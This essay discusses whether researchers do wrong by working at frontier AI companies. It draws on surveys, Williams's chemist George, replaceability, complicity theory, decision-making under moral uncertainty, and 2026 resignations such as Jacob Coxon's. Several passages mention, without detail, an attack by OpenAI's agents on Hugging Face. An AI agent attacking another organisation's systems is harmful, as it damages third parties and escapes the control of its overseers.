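Between 2016 and 2024, the expected date came 27 years closer. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Because changing the question moved the date by 56 years, the answers are a poor guide to timing.

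The 2023 survey, which AI Impacts reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), included a question directly relevant to premise 1. It asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Only 20% thought this more likely than not, so most respondents expected AI systems to still be opaque to users in 2028. Not all of them expected AI to turn out badly. About two thirds of the whole sample thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

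AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the December 2024 round of its survey. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was 18%. When asked which worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

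The field split into thirds, so the answers don't support a general claim that researchers want to stop or that they don't. The split also means that the Statement's first condition, a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe, was far from met when these researchers answered.

About 10% of the people invited took part in the survey. Worried researchers may have been more or less likely than others to reply, so the results could overstate or understate concern. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Most researchers have greater worries than extinction. In the same survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, in which only 3% named existential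 risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question.

The AAAI report and the AI Impacts answers predate the summer of 2026, so they can't show whether the attack on Hugging Face or Amodei's change of mind has moved opinion. The news site Cybernews ran a small online poll of 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Around 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Even so, almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

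Cybernews polled 103 people, so even if it had picked them at random, chance could shift the 40% who wanted a slowdown by about nine percentage points either way. That range includes the 34% from 2024, so the poll doesn't show that more researchers now want a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The two results are compatible because Sandle's figure also counts people who would stop altogether.

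Researchers' opinions are useful evidence about premises 1 to 3, which concern what AI systems are like and what they might do, but they have less authority on premise 4. Knowing how to train a network doesn't qualify anyone to decide what risks other people should bear, and many of the respondents earn their living from this work. The public appears to be more cautious. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% agreed with the Statement on Superintelligence and only 5% supported the status quo. The institute was campaigning for the Statement, which is a reason to treat the exact numbers with care. But the Pew Research Center, which has no such campaign, found a similar gap in 2025, when 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty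 years.

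## When taking part in the work is wrong

Most of the researchers who told AI Impacts that slower development would make them most optimistic presumably kept doing the work that sets its pace. They may still be consistent, because a person can believe that a whole field is doing wrong without believing that her resignation would put any of it right. Premise 5 of the objection, that individuals should not take part in a wrongful project, therefore needs its own argument. Moral philosophers have disagreed about it for half a century, often using weapons research as their example. We can assume for now that the rest of the objection is sound and developers should stop.

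### George the chemist

In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Bernard Williams imagines a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who will pursue the research with more zeal. He wants George to have the job partly because the other candidate alarms him.

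A utilitarian, who judges an act by how much well-being it produces, will easily conclude that George should accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this conclusion is wrong, and he also objects to how the utilitarian reaches it.

Williams traces the mistake to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. If George knows that refusing will lead to a worse outcome than accepting, the doctrine makes him responsible for the worse outcome, including whatever his rival does in the laboratory. Williams thinks people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot but offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, the deaths will follow from his refusal, but the captain will still have chosen them,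 and he would be lying if he said he had no alternative. Similarly, George's rival would decide for himself whether to work on weapons.

### What Williams means by integrity

Williams uses "integrity" to mean more than honesty. He distinguishes a person's mere tastes from their commitments, which are the projects their life is about. A commitment can be to a cause, a career or, in George's case, the abolition of chemical weapons. A utilitarian weighs the satisfaction George gets from his commitment together with everyone else's satisfactions, and tells him to give it up if the total goes against him. That total depends largely on other people's projects, so George must help to develop the weapons because the rival is enthusiastic about them. Williams considers this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because it separates his actions from his convictions.

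Williams doesn't think a utilitarian can meet his objection by counting George's misery too. It is only one man's misery, and a utilitarian has to regard it as irrational, since George would feel guilty for doing what is right by utilitarian standards. George himself takes his revulsion as a sign that the work is wrong, not as an unpleasant experience to weigh against other experiences.

Williams still allows that other considerations can outweigh integrity. He supposes that Jim probably should shoot, and he asks how much it matters that the villagers are real people standing in front of him. An AI researcher who could prevent a catastrophe by joining a company would be in something like Jim's position, but one who would only do the job a little more cautiously than the next applicant is much closer to George.

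William MacAskill, a philosopher who studies how people can do the most good, has a better reply to Williams than counting George's misery. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but points out that a commitment can rest on a mistake. He imagines a climate campaigner who recoils from working for a petrochemical company. If she opposes such companies because she wants less damage to the climate, and she could reduce the damage by taking the job and donating her salary, integrity requires her to revise her attitude. His real example is Friedrich Engels, who hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research.

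The Engels case shows that people can work inside something they oppose without betraying themselves, but it doesn't refute Williams. Engels took the job as part of his own plan to promote communism, whereas George would be giving up his plan because of somebody else's. If George only wants there to be fewer weapons, the older chemist's warning about a keener replacement gives him a reason to take the job. But the warning doesn't weaken his reason for refusing if he is committed to never making weapons, as a pacifist is committed to never killing.

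But integrity can't support premise 5 by itself, because it gives a reason only to people who already have the commitment. An engineer who has never worried about AI wouldn't betray any commitment by training the next model. If it is still wrong for her to train it, that must be because of what the work does to other people, or because of her part in it.

### Replaceability

MacAskill's paper also contains the standard argument that one person's part in a project matters less than it seems. His main character, Sophie, is considering a charity job in which she would save ten lives a week. If she turned it down, the charity would hire somebody slightly less efficient, who might save nine. Taking the job would therefore save only one extra life a week.

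The same reasoning applies to harm. MacAskill imagines Sophie as an engineer for a petrochemical company. Somebody else would take the job if she didn't, and he sees no reason to think she would cause more emissions than that person. In that case, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people she helps with her donations are better off. He contrasts her with a commodity trader, who may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. He thinks the trader needs a stronger justification, because she harms some people who would otherwise have escaped that harm.

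Catastrophic AI risk resembles carbon emissions in this respect, since everyone shares it whoever does the work. Suppose the best candidate for a job at an AI company would contribute 1.0 unit of progress a year, and the next candidate 0.9. If the company hires the best candidate, her direct effect is

1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1

If the progress is harmful, she adds only a tenth of the harm that her work seems to do.

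However, MacAskill's defence of the petrochemical engineer doesn't fully apply to work at an AI company. It depends on the engineer doing no more harm than her replacement would. An AI company tries to hire the person who will advance its models most, so the qualities that get an applicant the job also make her contribution larger than the runner-up's. Even if she is responsible for only a tenth of a very large harm, that can still be more harm than most people do in a lifetime.

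A researcher might plan to work badly on purpose. MacAskill praises Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis inefficiently and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews. In a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a more ordinary version, in which a weapons scientist works just hard enough to avoid being fired. Glover doubts that most people could keep this up, because constant pretence in one part of life tends to spread to the others, and a person who despises what he does every day may lose the self-respect that moral behaviour depends on.

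### What the sum leaves out

The figure of 0.1 also assumes that the second candidate disappears once the company has rejected him. In reality he will probably take another job, perhaps at a rival AI company, and push someone else out of it. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this chain of replacements the Iteration Effect. Suppose there are three similar jobs, and the four best candidates would contribute 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 wherever they worked:

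- If the best candidate joins the field, the three jobs produce 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.7 units.
- If she stays out, they produce 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 units.

Her effect on the field is 0.3, three times the direct effect. The middle terms cancel, so her effect is always her own contribution minus that of whoever ends up outside the field. If companies are growing so fast that they would hire every good candidate, nobody ends up outside, and her effect is 1.0.

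Scarce talent has a similar result. If there is a 40% chance that the job would stay empty for the year without her, her expected effect on the company is

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.46

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had promoted the replaceability argument, but later warned readers about it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It argued that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and that anyone who claims to have little effect because they are replaceable needs a much more detailed analysis. Christiano's *Replaceability* (2013) also considers how taking a job affects the labour market and other parts of the economy. For instance, an extra engineer may slightly lower what companies must pay the others, which makes it cheaper to hire more.

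The sum also leaves out what she would do instead. Glover observes that a scientist who cares about the social value of research could refuse the weapons job and look for a useful project, while his rivals for the job may not choose their work for its social value. An AI engineer who could do good safety work outside the company gives that up by joining, even if her direct effect inside is zero.

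A scientist's choice can also influence other people. Glover thinks a scientist who accepts weapons work makes it a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, while one who refuses on principle may slightly improve the moral climate and remains free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Williams suspects that people often exaggerate such effects to reach a respectable conclusion, and he thinks George is too obscure to set a precedent. Glover largely agrees about obscure people, and admits that a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other job offers might have no good consequentialist reason to refuse.

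Occasionally, though, one departure leads to others. Glover uses the word "spiral" for cases in which the number of people already doing something affects whether more people do it, as when a fall in demand for a currency frightens off further buyers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an engineer's resignation would lead 50 colleagues to resign too. A company can replace one person with someone nearly as good, but it would struggle to replace 50 at once, so suppose the replacements are only half as productive. The expected effect is

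0.01 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.25

which is larger than the direct effect of 0.1. Nobody knows the real chance, and for most junior employees it may be close to zero.

The chance to act together later can also be a reason to stay. One commenter on an online post, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50% but still advised worried employees not to resign. The commenter thought that anyone who replaced them would be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger, and that worried staff might later be able to press together for a pause. The older chemist makes the same argument about replacements to George, and the commenter adds the hope of a pause. That hope makes sense only if the employees would really act when the time came, and years of salary and friendship might make them less willing to.

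### Complicity

Adding up an act's effects may also miss part of what makes it wrong. If a person drives the getaway car in a robbery, she has taken part in the robbery even if three other drivers had volunteered. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, takes up this problem in his book *Complicity*. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk he gave about the book, he begins with the common assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could control whether it occurred. But groups do terrible things in which no single member made a difference or had control, and under these assumptions no one would be accountable for them.

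Kutz answers that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, whether or not their own part changes the outcome. One of his examples is an engineer who helps design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, starts from Kutz's principle to explain how individuals can share the blame for a wrong such as genocide, which is more than a collection of separate murders.

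On its own, this principle could make many people accountable for an AI model, including the cook in the company canteen. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguish between such people by defining complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are principals rather than accomplices, and each bears full responsibility. People whose involvement could have no effect are not complicit, though they may deserve criticism for something else, such as ignoring the wrong.

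Between these extremes, complicity comes in degrees. In their earlier book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the relation as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

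Responsibility is zero if the helper acted involuntarily, or if she neither knew nor should have known that she was contributing to something wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame. A postman in Nazi Germany who delivered plans for mass murder would also be blameless if he could not have known what was in the envelopes. A helper who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame under the first half of the formula, and one who does share it is more to blame.

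The size of a contribution depends partly on how central it is. A person who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin is essential if the murder could hardly have happened otherwise. A second assassin, waiting in case the first one misses, is only potentially essential. The size also depends on how close the contribution is to the harm and whether the helper can still undo what she did.

Katz, who writes about consumers' share in companies' wrongdoing, objects that a causal test brings back the problem Kutz began with, since one purchase seems to cause nothing. The objection is weaker for employees, because an engineer who trains a model has helped to cause it, even if someone else would have trained it had she refused. Similarly, a bullet that kills someone causes the death even if another gunman was ready to fire.

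### An engineer, an interpretability researcher and an academic

In this example, a company does wrong by training a dangerously capable model. An engineer runs its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A colleague does interpretability research. An academic elsewhere once published a method that the company now uses to train models more cheaply. The formula can be used to compare these three people. The badness of the wrong is set at 1, and all the numbers below are invented, only to show how the factors combine.

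| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Interpretability researcher | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Academic, when first publishing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| The same academic, publishing an improvement after learning how the company uses the method | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The engineer's contribution is central and close to the harm, and she knows what she is building. If she also believes in the project and helps to plan it, the table understates her blame, because she is then a principal. On Lepora and Goodin's account, training the model is then the wrong itself, and she is one of the people doing it. If she dislikes the race and stays for the salary, her shared purpose may be zero, but her blame is still 0.5.

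The interpretability researcher's case is the hardest to judge, because the company can use her findings both to catch a dangerous model and to train a stronger one. Her presence may also reassure customers and regulators. She can foresee all this, so she can't claim ignorance as an excuse. Estimating her contribution at 0.1 would be far too low if the company relied on her tools to justify each new training run, and too high if it ignored them.

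Lepora and Goodin studied a similar dilemma among aid organisations in the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994. Feeding people in a place that a warlord controls may also feed his soldiers. They think helping can still be right, but they insist that helpers should recognise the harm they contribute to and not excuse themselves because their intentions are pure. So the researcher can't justify her work just by calling it safety work. She has to ask what the company does with it, and whether the good it does outweighs the help it gives to the next model.

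The academic's responsibility depends mostly on what he knew. His method may contribute more to the model than anything the interpretability researcher does, but he may have had no particular reason to expect it to be used this way when he published it. Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible for what they could and should have found out, so deliberate ignorance is no defence. Unlike the engineer, who can stop tomorrow, the academic can't withdraw a method that everyone already has, but he can still choose whether to publish the improvement.

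### When everyone says it will happen anyway

All three might say that the company would have trained the model without them. Glover notes that there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, so if this excuse works for a weapons scientist, it seems to work for killers and torturers too.

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes eight engineers and the company employs ten. Each of the ten can truthfully say that the training would go ahead without her. If that excuses one of them, it excuses them all, and nobody is to blame for something that ten people did on purpose. *Who is responsible*, a discussion of shared blame, points out that criminals could then escape blame by recruiting one more accomplice than they needed. An AI company could ease its engineers' consciences in the same way, by hiring more of them than the training requires.

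In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Bean Counting* (2013), they leave "pleased to have done no harm" because nobody notices the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if nobody could detect that fraction. For example, if a thousand people build a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each is responsible for eight of the 8,000 expected deaths. Dividing responsibility equally is crude, and Glover doesn't apply the rule to all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections, in which a vote that doesn't change the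 winner has no direct effect.

The bandits aren't replaceable, though. They would be if a 101st bandit were waiting outside the village to take the place of anyone who dropped out. Staying at home would then save nobody's lunch, but a bandit who joined the raid would still have robbed the villagers. If a harm would have happened anyway, refusing to take part may achieve little, which matters a lot to someone with a family to feed, but it doesn't follow that the person who takes part has done nothing wrong.

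Glover doesn't think the familiar question of what would happen if everybody did the same answers the weapons scientist's argument. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that one must describe the act fully, so the question becomes what would happen if every qualified scientist took a weapons job that an equally qualified scientist would otherwise take. Not much would change, which is what the weapons scientist said in the first place. If the test instead ignores how other people will behave, it can lead to terrible decisions, such as one country disarming while its enemies stay armed.

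The excuse that someone else will do the work is also weak when everyone relies on it. Each person who uses it is predicting what others facing the same choice will do, and they may be predicting the same about her. If two companies each go ahead only because the other would, both are right about their rival, but neither has any other reason to continue. Amodei's claim that the forces driving AI are too powerful to stop is partly a prediction of this kind, since his own company is one of those forces. Anyone who uses the excuse sincerely should therefore welcome an enforceable rule that stops everybody, and an employee or company that uses it while opposing every such rule probably has another motive.

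### Deciding without knowing whether the work is wrong

This section has so far assumed that the work is wrong, and nobody can be complicit in it otherwise. In practice, a person with a job offer may not know whether it is wrong. She may be unsure how dangerous the systems are and whether it is ethical to take the risk.

Acting on whichever view seems most likely is the simplest policy, but it ignores how bad it would be to be wrong. Under this policy, someone who is 70% sure that the work is fine would take the job. A hunter who is 70% sure that the shape in the bushes is a deer shouldn't shoot, because shooting a person would be so much worse than missing a deer.

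*Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, another paper by MacAskill, discusses a method that takes the stakes into account, called maximising expected choice-worthiness. It treats moral views much as a gambler treats possible outcomes:

1. List the moral views that seem credible, and give each a probability.
2. For each view, estimate how strongly it favours or condemns the choice.
3. Multiply the two, and add up the results.

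Suppose the candidate gives a 30% probability to the view that joining is gravely wrong, which she scores at −100, and 70% to the view that it is mildly good, at +20. Declining scores 0 on both. The total for joining is

0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 20 = −16

so she should decline, even though she thinks the work is probably fine. If she thought that her particular job would do a great deal of good and scored it at +50, the total would be +5 and she should accept. The two sides balance at about +43.

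The second step is difficult because someone who thinks that imposing the risk violates people's rights doesn't measure wrongness in the same units as someone who counts lives. It is hard to say what would make the −100 and the +20 comparable. MacAskill has suggested extending the method by borrowing from voting, which can combine rankings without a common scale. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero doesn't favour maximising expected moral value, partly because of cases like abortion. The title of his paper, *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, suggests a simpler rule for people in doubt.

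That rule is attractive for an AI engineer with several good offers, because almost nobody thinks it is wrong to turn down a job. If she is cautious, she gives up some money and perhaps an interesting career. The rule gives less guidance to someone who believes that refusing could lead to deaths, either because she would be unusually good at making the models safer or because, like Bostrom, she counts the deaths that delay would cause. She could look for work that both views permit, such as testing models for an organisation that doesn't build them. George's case is hard largely because he had no such alternative.

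Being unsure also doesn't excuse a person from finding out more. By Lepora and Goodin's standard, an engineer who could have learned what her company was doing with her work but chose not to ask is as responsible as if she had known. She should be suspicious of her own estimates, because a salary can bias them. If she was 50% sure that the work was wrong before the company made her an offer and 30% sure afterwards, she should be able to say what she learned in between that justifies the change.

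## What researchers have done, and how to weigh a job offer

Scientists faced this kind of decision long before AI companies existed. In 1946 an engineer working on guided missiles asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused, in a letter that *The Atlantic* published in January 1947. He thought such missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he said he would publish no more work that could do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists. He admitted that the engineer could find the old paper elsewhere, so the refusal was mostly a protest.

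The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, so he left. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and that others agreed with him but feared for their careers.

Both men objected to how people would use the weapons, and neither complained that the designers didn't understand the weapons. Researchers who leave AI companies often have several motives, and the opacity of the systems may be only one of them.

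### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he believed Anthropic was more open about safety. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Coxon took his concerns to his managers at Anthropic. *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), in The Free Press Journal, reports that he arranged to move from training models to safety research. He resigned a week after the move. He told an interviewer that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race".

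He announced his decision on X on 8 September 2026, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts, which the Indian news site Mathrubhumi reproduced, contain four separate complaints:

- Companies are racing towards AI that improves itself, and Anthropic's staff continue because they think nobody else would be as responsible.
- A private company should not take such a gamble on everyone's behalf.
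- Anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry needs extraordinary confidence that there is no better way, and the companies haven't earned it.
- Nobody understands the systems well enough. He asked other researchers whether they wanted to start a superintelligent training run "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

Only the last complaint is premise 1 of the objection. Coxon could still object that a private company was deciding for everybody even if interpretability succeeded, and ending the race would still leave him free to object to training a superintelligence that nobody understood.

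In later interviews he connected the complaints. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems that build their successors could compress decades of research into months. If people still don't understand the systems by then, he expects some highly dangerous ones by the end of 2027. On this view, fast progress is dangerous largely because people can't understand the systems quickly enough, a worry Wiener raised in 1959.

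In November Coxon added that a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors was a major reason he left. It shows how much less computation the company needs to train a model of a given quality, and the line curves upwards even on a scale where each step means ten times more. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) points out that the vertical axis has no numbers and that the points are illustrative, according to a footnote. Omar Khattab of MIT thought this left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee called the footnote ordinary legal wording. The line also runs to October, a month after Coxon left, so he presumably had earlier figures in mind. The chart is about speed and doesn't show how well the company understands its models.

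Coxon's critics complained that he offered no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted documents, dates and examples of managers ignoring warnings. The lack of evidence would be a serious fault if Coxon had accused Anthropic of misconduct, but he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. His complaint about understanding didn't need leaked documents either, since Amodei had said much the same in print. But the lack of detail left lawmakers with little to act on, and Coxon called for a temporary ban on improving models without saying how to enforce it.

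### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger, who did not resign, added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to find a plan.

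Lacking a plan is a different problem from lacking understanding, but Hubinger's admission still supports premise 2. He is one of the people best placed to show that the danger is small, and he thinks it is large. His 10% is a personal estimate, like the others in this debate.

Hubinger can believe all this and still have a reason to stay, because his job is to look for the plan that he says is missing. If he resigned, fewer people would be looking. A pretraining engineer who shared his estimate couldn't give that reason for staying, because her work speeds up development of the system that needs the plan. Many people still found Hubinger's position intolerable. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and he found the replies from inside the company more shocking than the resignation.

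Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also spoke up without leaving the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports Marks's view that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". This view is closer than Hubinger's remark to the objection that developers don't understand their systems, since a developer who can only nudge a system can't predict what it will do in a new situation. Marks said the companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

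Two months earlier, in July 2026, a large number of employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the United States government to support some means of deliberately slowing AI development. Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatures, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports more than 1,100. Because the letter was about speed, a person could sign it out of fear for jobs or national security without being particularly worried about opacity.

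Employees could consistently sign the letter and stay at their companies, since it asked the government for something close to a common rule. Signing carried little risk for each of them, because a company can't easily punish a thousand people at once, so a signature doesn't show what a person would give up. By November the signatories had helped to change the debate, but they had not obtained what they asked for because the Trump administration resisted any such slowdown.

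### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. His essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), is unusual because he accepts most of the objection. He gives a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify that risk, given how little anyone knows about building it safely.

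He wants governments and companies to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until there is "a radically better understanding of how to do so safely". This is almost word for word the objection's conclusion, but knowing how to build a system safely is broader than being able to explain its parameters, and a mathematical guarantee might also satisfy him.

Carlsmith can hold these views and take the job only if he rejects premise 5, that individuals should not take part in a wrongful project. He wants everyone to hold back at once, and turning down a job would not bring that about. It also matters that he would work on how Claude should behave, not on making it more capable. But a better character may make Claude easier to sell, and having a well-known critic on staff may make the company look more trustworthy than Carlsmith thinks it is.

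When a reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, he replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but first wanted to think through the statement's demand for strong public support. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to leave the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely.

### Departures for other reasons

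News reports tend to group resignations together. In February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that they shared ethical concerns, though their exact reasons varied. One of those who left, Mrinank Sharma, had led safeguards research at Anthropic and wrote to his colleagues that the world was in peril.

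Sharma's letter, which he published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, gives little support to the objection from lack of understanding. He names AI as one of a series of connected crises. He says he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the company and in society. He wanted to act with integrity and perhaps study poetry. He sounds like Wiener when he says that wisdom must grow in equal measure to humanity's power over the world, but he means people's wisdom about how to live, which a perfect explanation of every neural network would not provide.

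Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 because of a contract with the Pentagon. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he thought the contract lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Before leaving, he won support from more than 250 colleagues for a petition and sent management a 25-page alternative. Like Wiener, he objected to a particular use of the technology. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, objected to the company's priorities, complaining that it put products ahead of safety.

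David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI who announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, holds a view closer to Coxon's. Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that he wants companies to learn from safety work in other industries and to find ways to ensure that the most capable models behave well without direct supervision. He is asking for the kind of assurance that, according to premise 2, is missing.

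These resignations show that informed people leave for serious reasons, but it would be a mistake to treat them all as support for one argument. People who leave and write about it also get far more attention than those who quietly stay.

### Money, colleagues and judgement

Rotblat's colleagues feared for their careers. AI researchers have more to lose. Most of Coxon's former colleagues became multimillionaires when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). None of these cases shows how much such sums change people's judgement. The evidence is self-reported, which makes it weak because people may not notice their own bias.

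Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before he would have owned any. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but kept them, explaining that he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. His example suggests that public criticism can change someone's decision when private conviction has not, even if they have already made one large sacrifice.

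Carlsmith accepted shares and explained the conflict of interest they create. If a company drops out of the race for safety reasons, its shareholders lose money, including the employees whose advice led to the decision. He wanted the shares partly to donate and partly for freedom, his family and his own projects. To limit their influence on him, he plans to keep his spending low enough that he could leave comfortably, and he may give up the shares if his role or the situation changes. He adds that refusing shares would not remove the conflict entirely, because an employee may also want to protect a salary.

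The comments below his essay contain the clearest disagreement on the subject. One Anthropic employee wrote that he rarely thought about his shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. He thought he was influenced much more by his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being an insider. A reader replied that not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. Another recalled the argument that having friends who all believe something may distort judgement more than shares do, and concluded that employees need a plan for both.

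Promising to donate shares only partly removes an employee's conflict of interest. One employee described a scheme in which Anthropic adds $3 for every $1 that relatively early staff give to charity, on up to half of their shares. Someone with $4 million in shares could donate $2 million, and the match would bring the total to $8 million. If a halt in training cut the share price by half, her charities would lose $4 million. She would no longer profit personally from the donated shares, but she would still have a reason to want the company to prosper, and she may find that reason harder to distrust because it feels unselfish.

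Marks's impression is that the most senior employees are the most worried. Senior staff usually own the most shares, so wealth evidently doesn't stop people from believing in the danger. But it could still affect what they think they should do about it. A person may find it easier to admit a 10% risk of extinction than to conclude that she should stop doing the work.

### What career advisers recommend

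80,000 Hours thinks working at a leading AI company could do a lot of good or a lot of harm. Its 2024 review, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, says this work is important to consider and cites career growth and the chance to shape a company's approach to safety. It also warns that some roles could do substantial harm and that people should probably avoid some of them. A later version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, says certain jobs there may be among the best for reducing risk, because the companies do much of the important work on safety, governance and security.

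That version, still online in September 2026, described the leading companies "as of summer 2024", so its advice predates the attack on Hugging Face and the recent increase in speed. In a May 2026 interview summarised by Qureshi (2026), the organisation's co-founder, Benjamin Todd, argued that AI research could be automated within a few years and that this should change how people plan their careers. If he is right, gaining experience is a weaker reason to join an AI company, because a person who plans to spend five years learning before she does any good may find that the important decisions have already been made.

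Other people in the AI safety community advise every engineer who asks to refuse. They argue that the companies' main product is faster progress towards superhuman machines, and that most safety work done inside them either improves the next model or excuses building it. They reply to the usual reasons for joining as follows:

- **Raising the alarm.** Companies show their most sensitive information to senior staff, so a newcomer may never see it. An employee who speaks out can usually do so only once, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders.
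- **Changing the company.** An employee would have to gain influence, keep her own views under pressure, and then push the company against its financial interests.
- **Gaining experience.** Anyone good enough for an AI company to hire can probably do good research somewhere else already.
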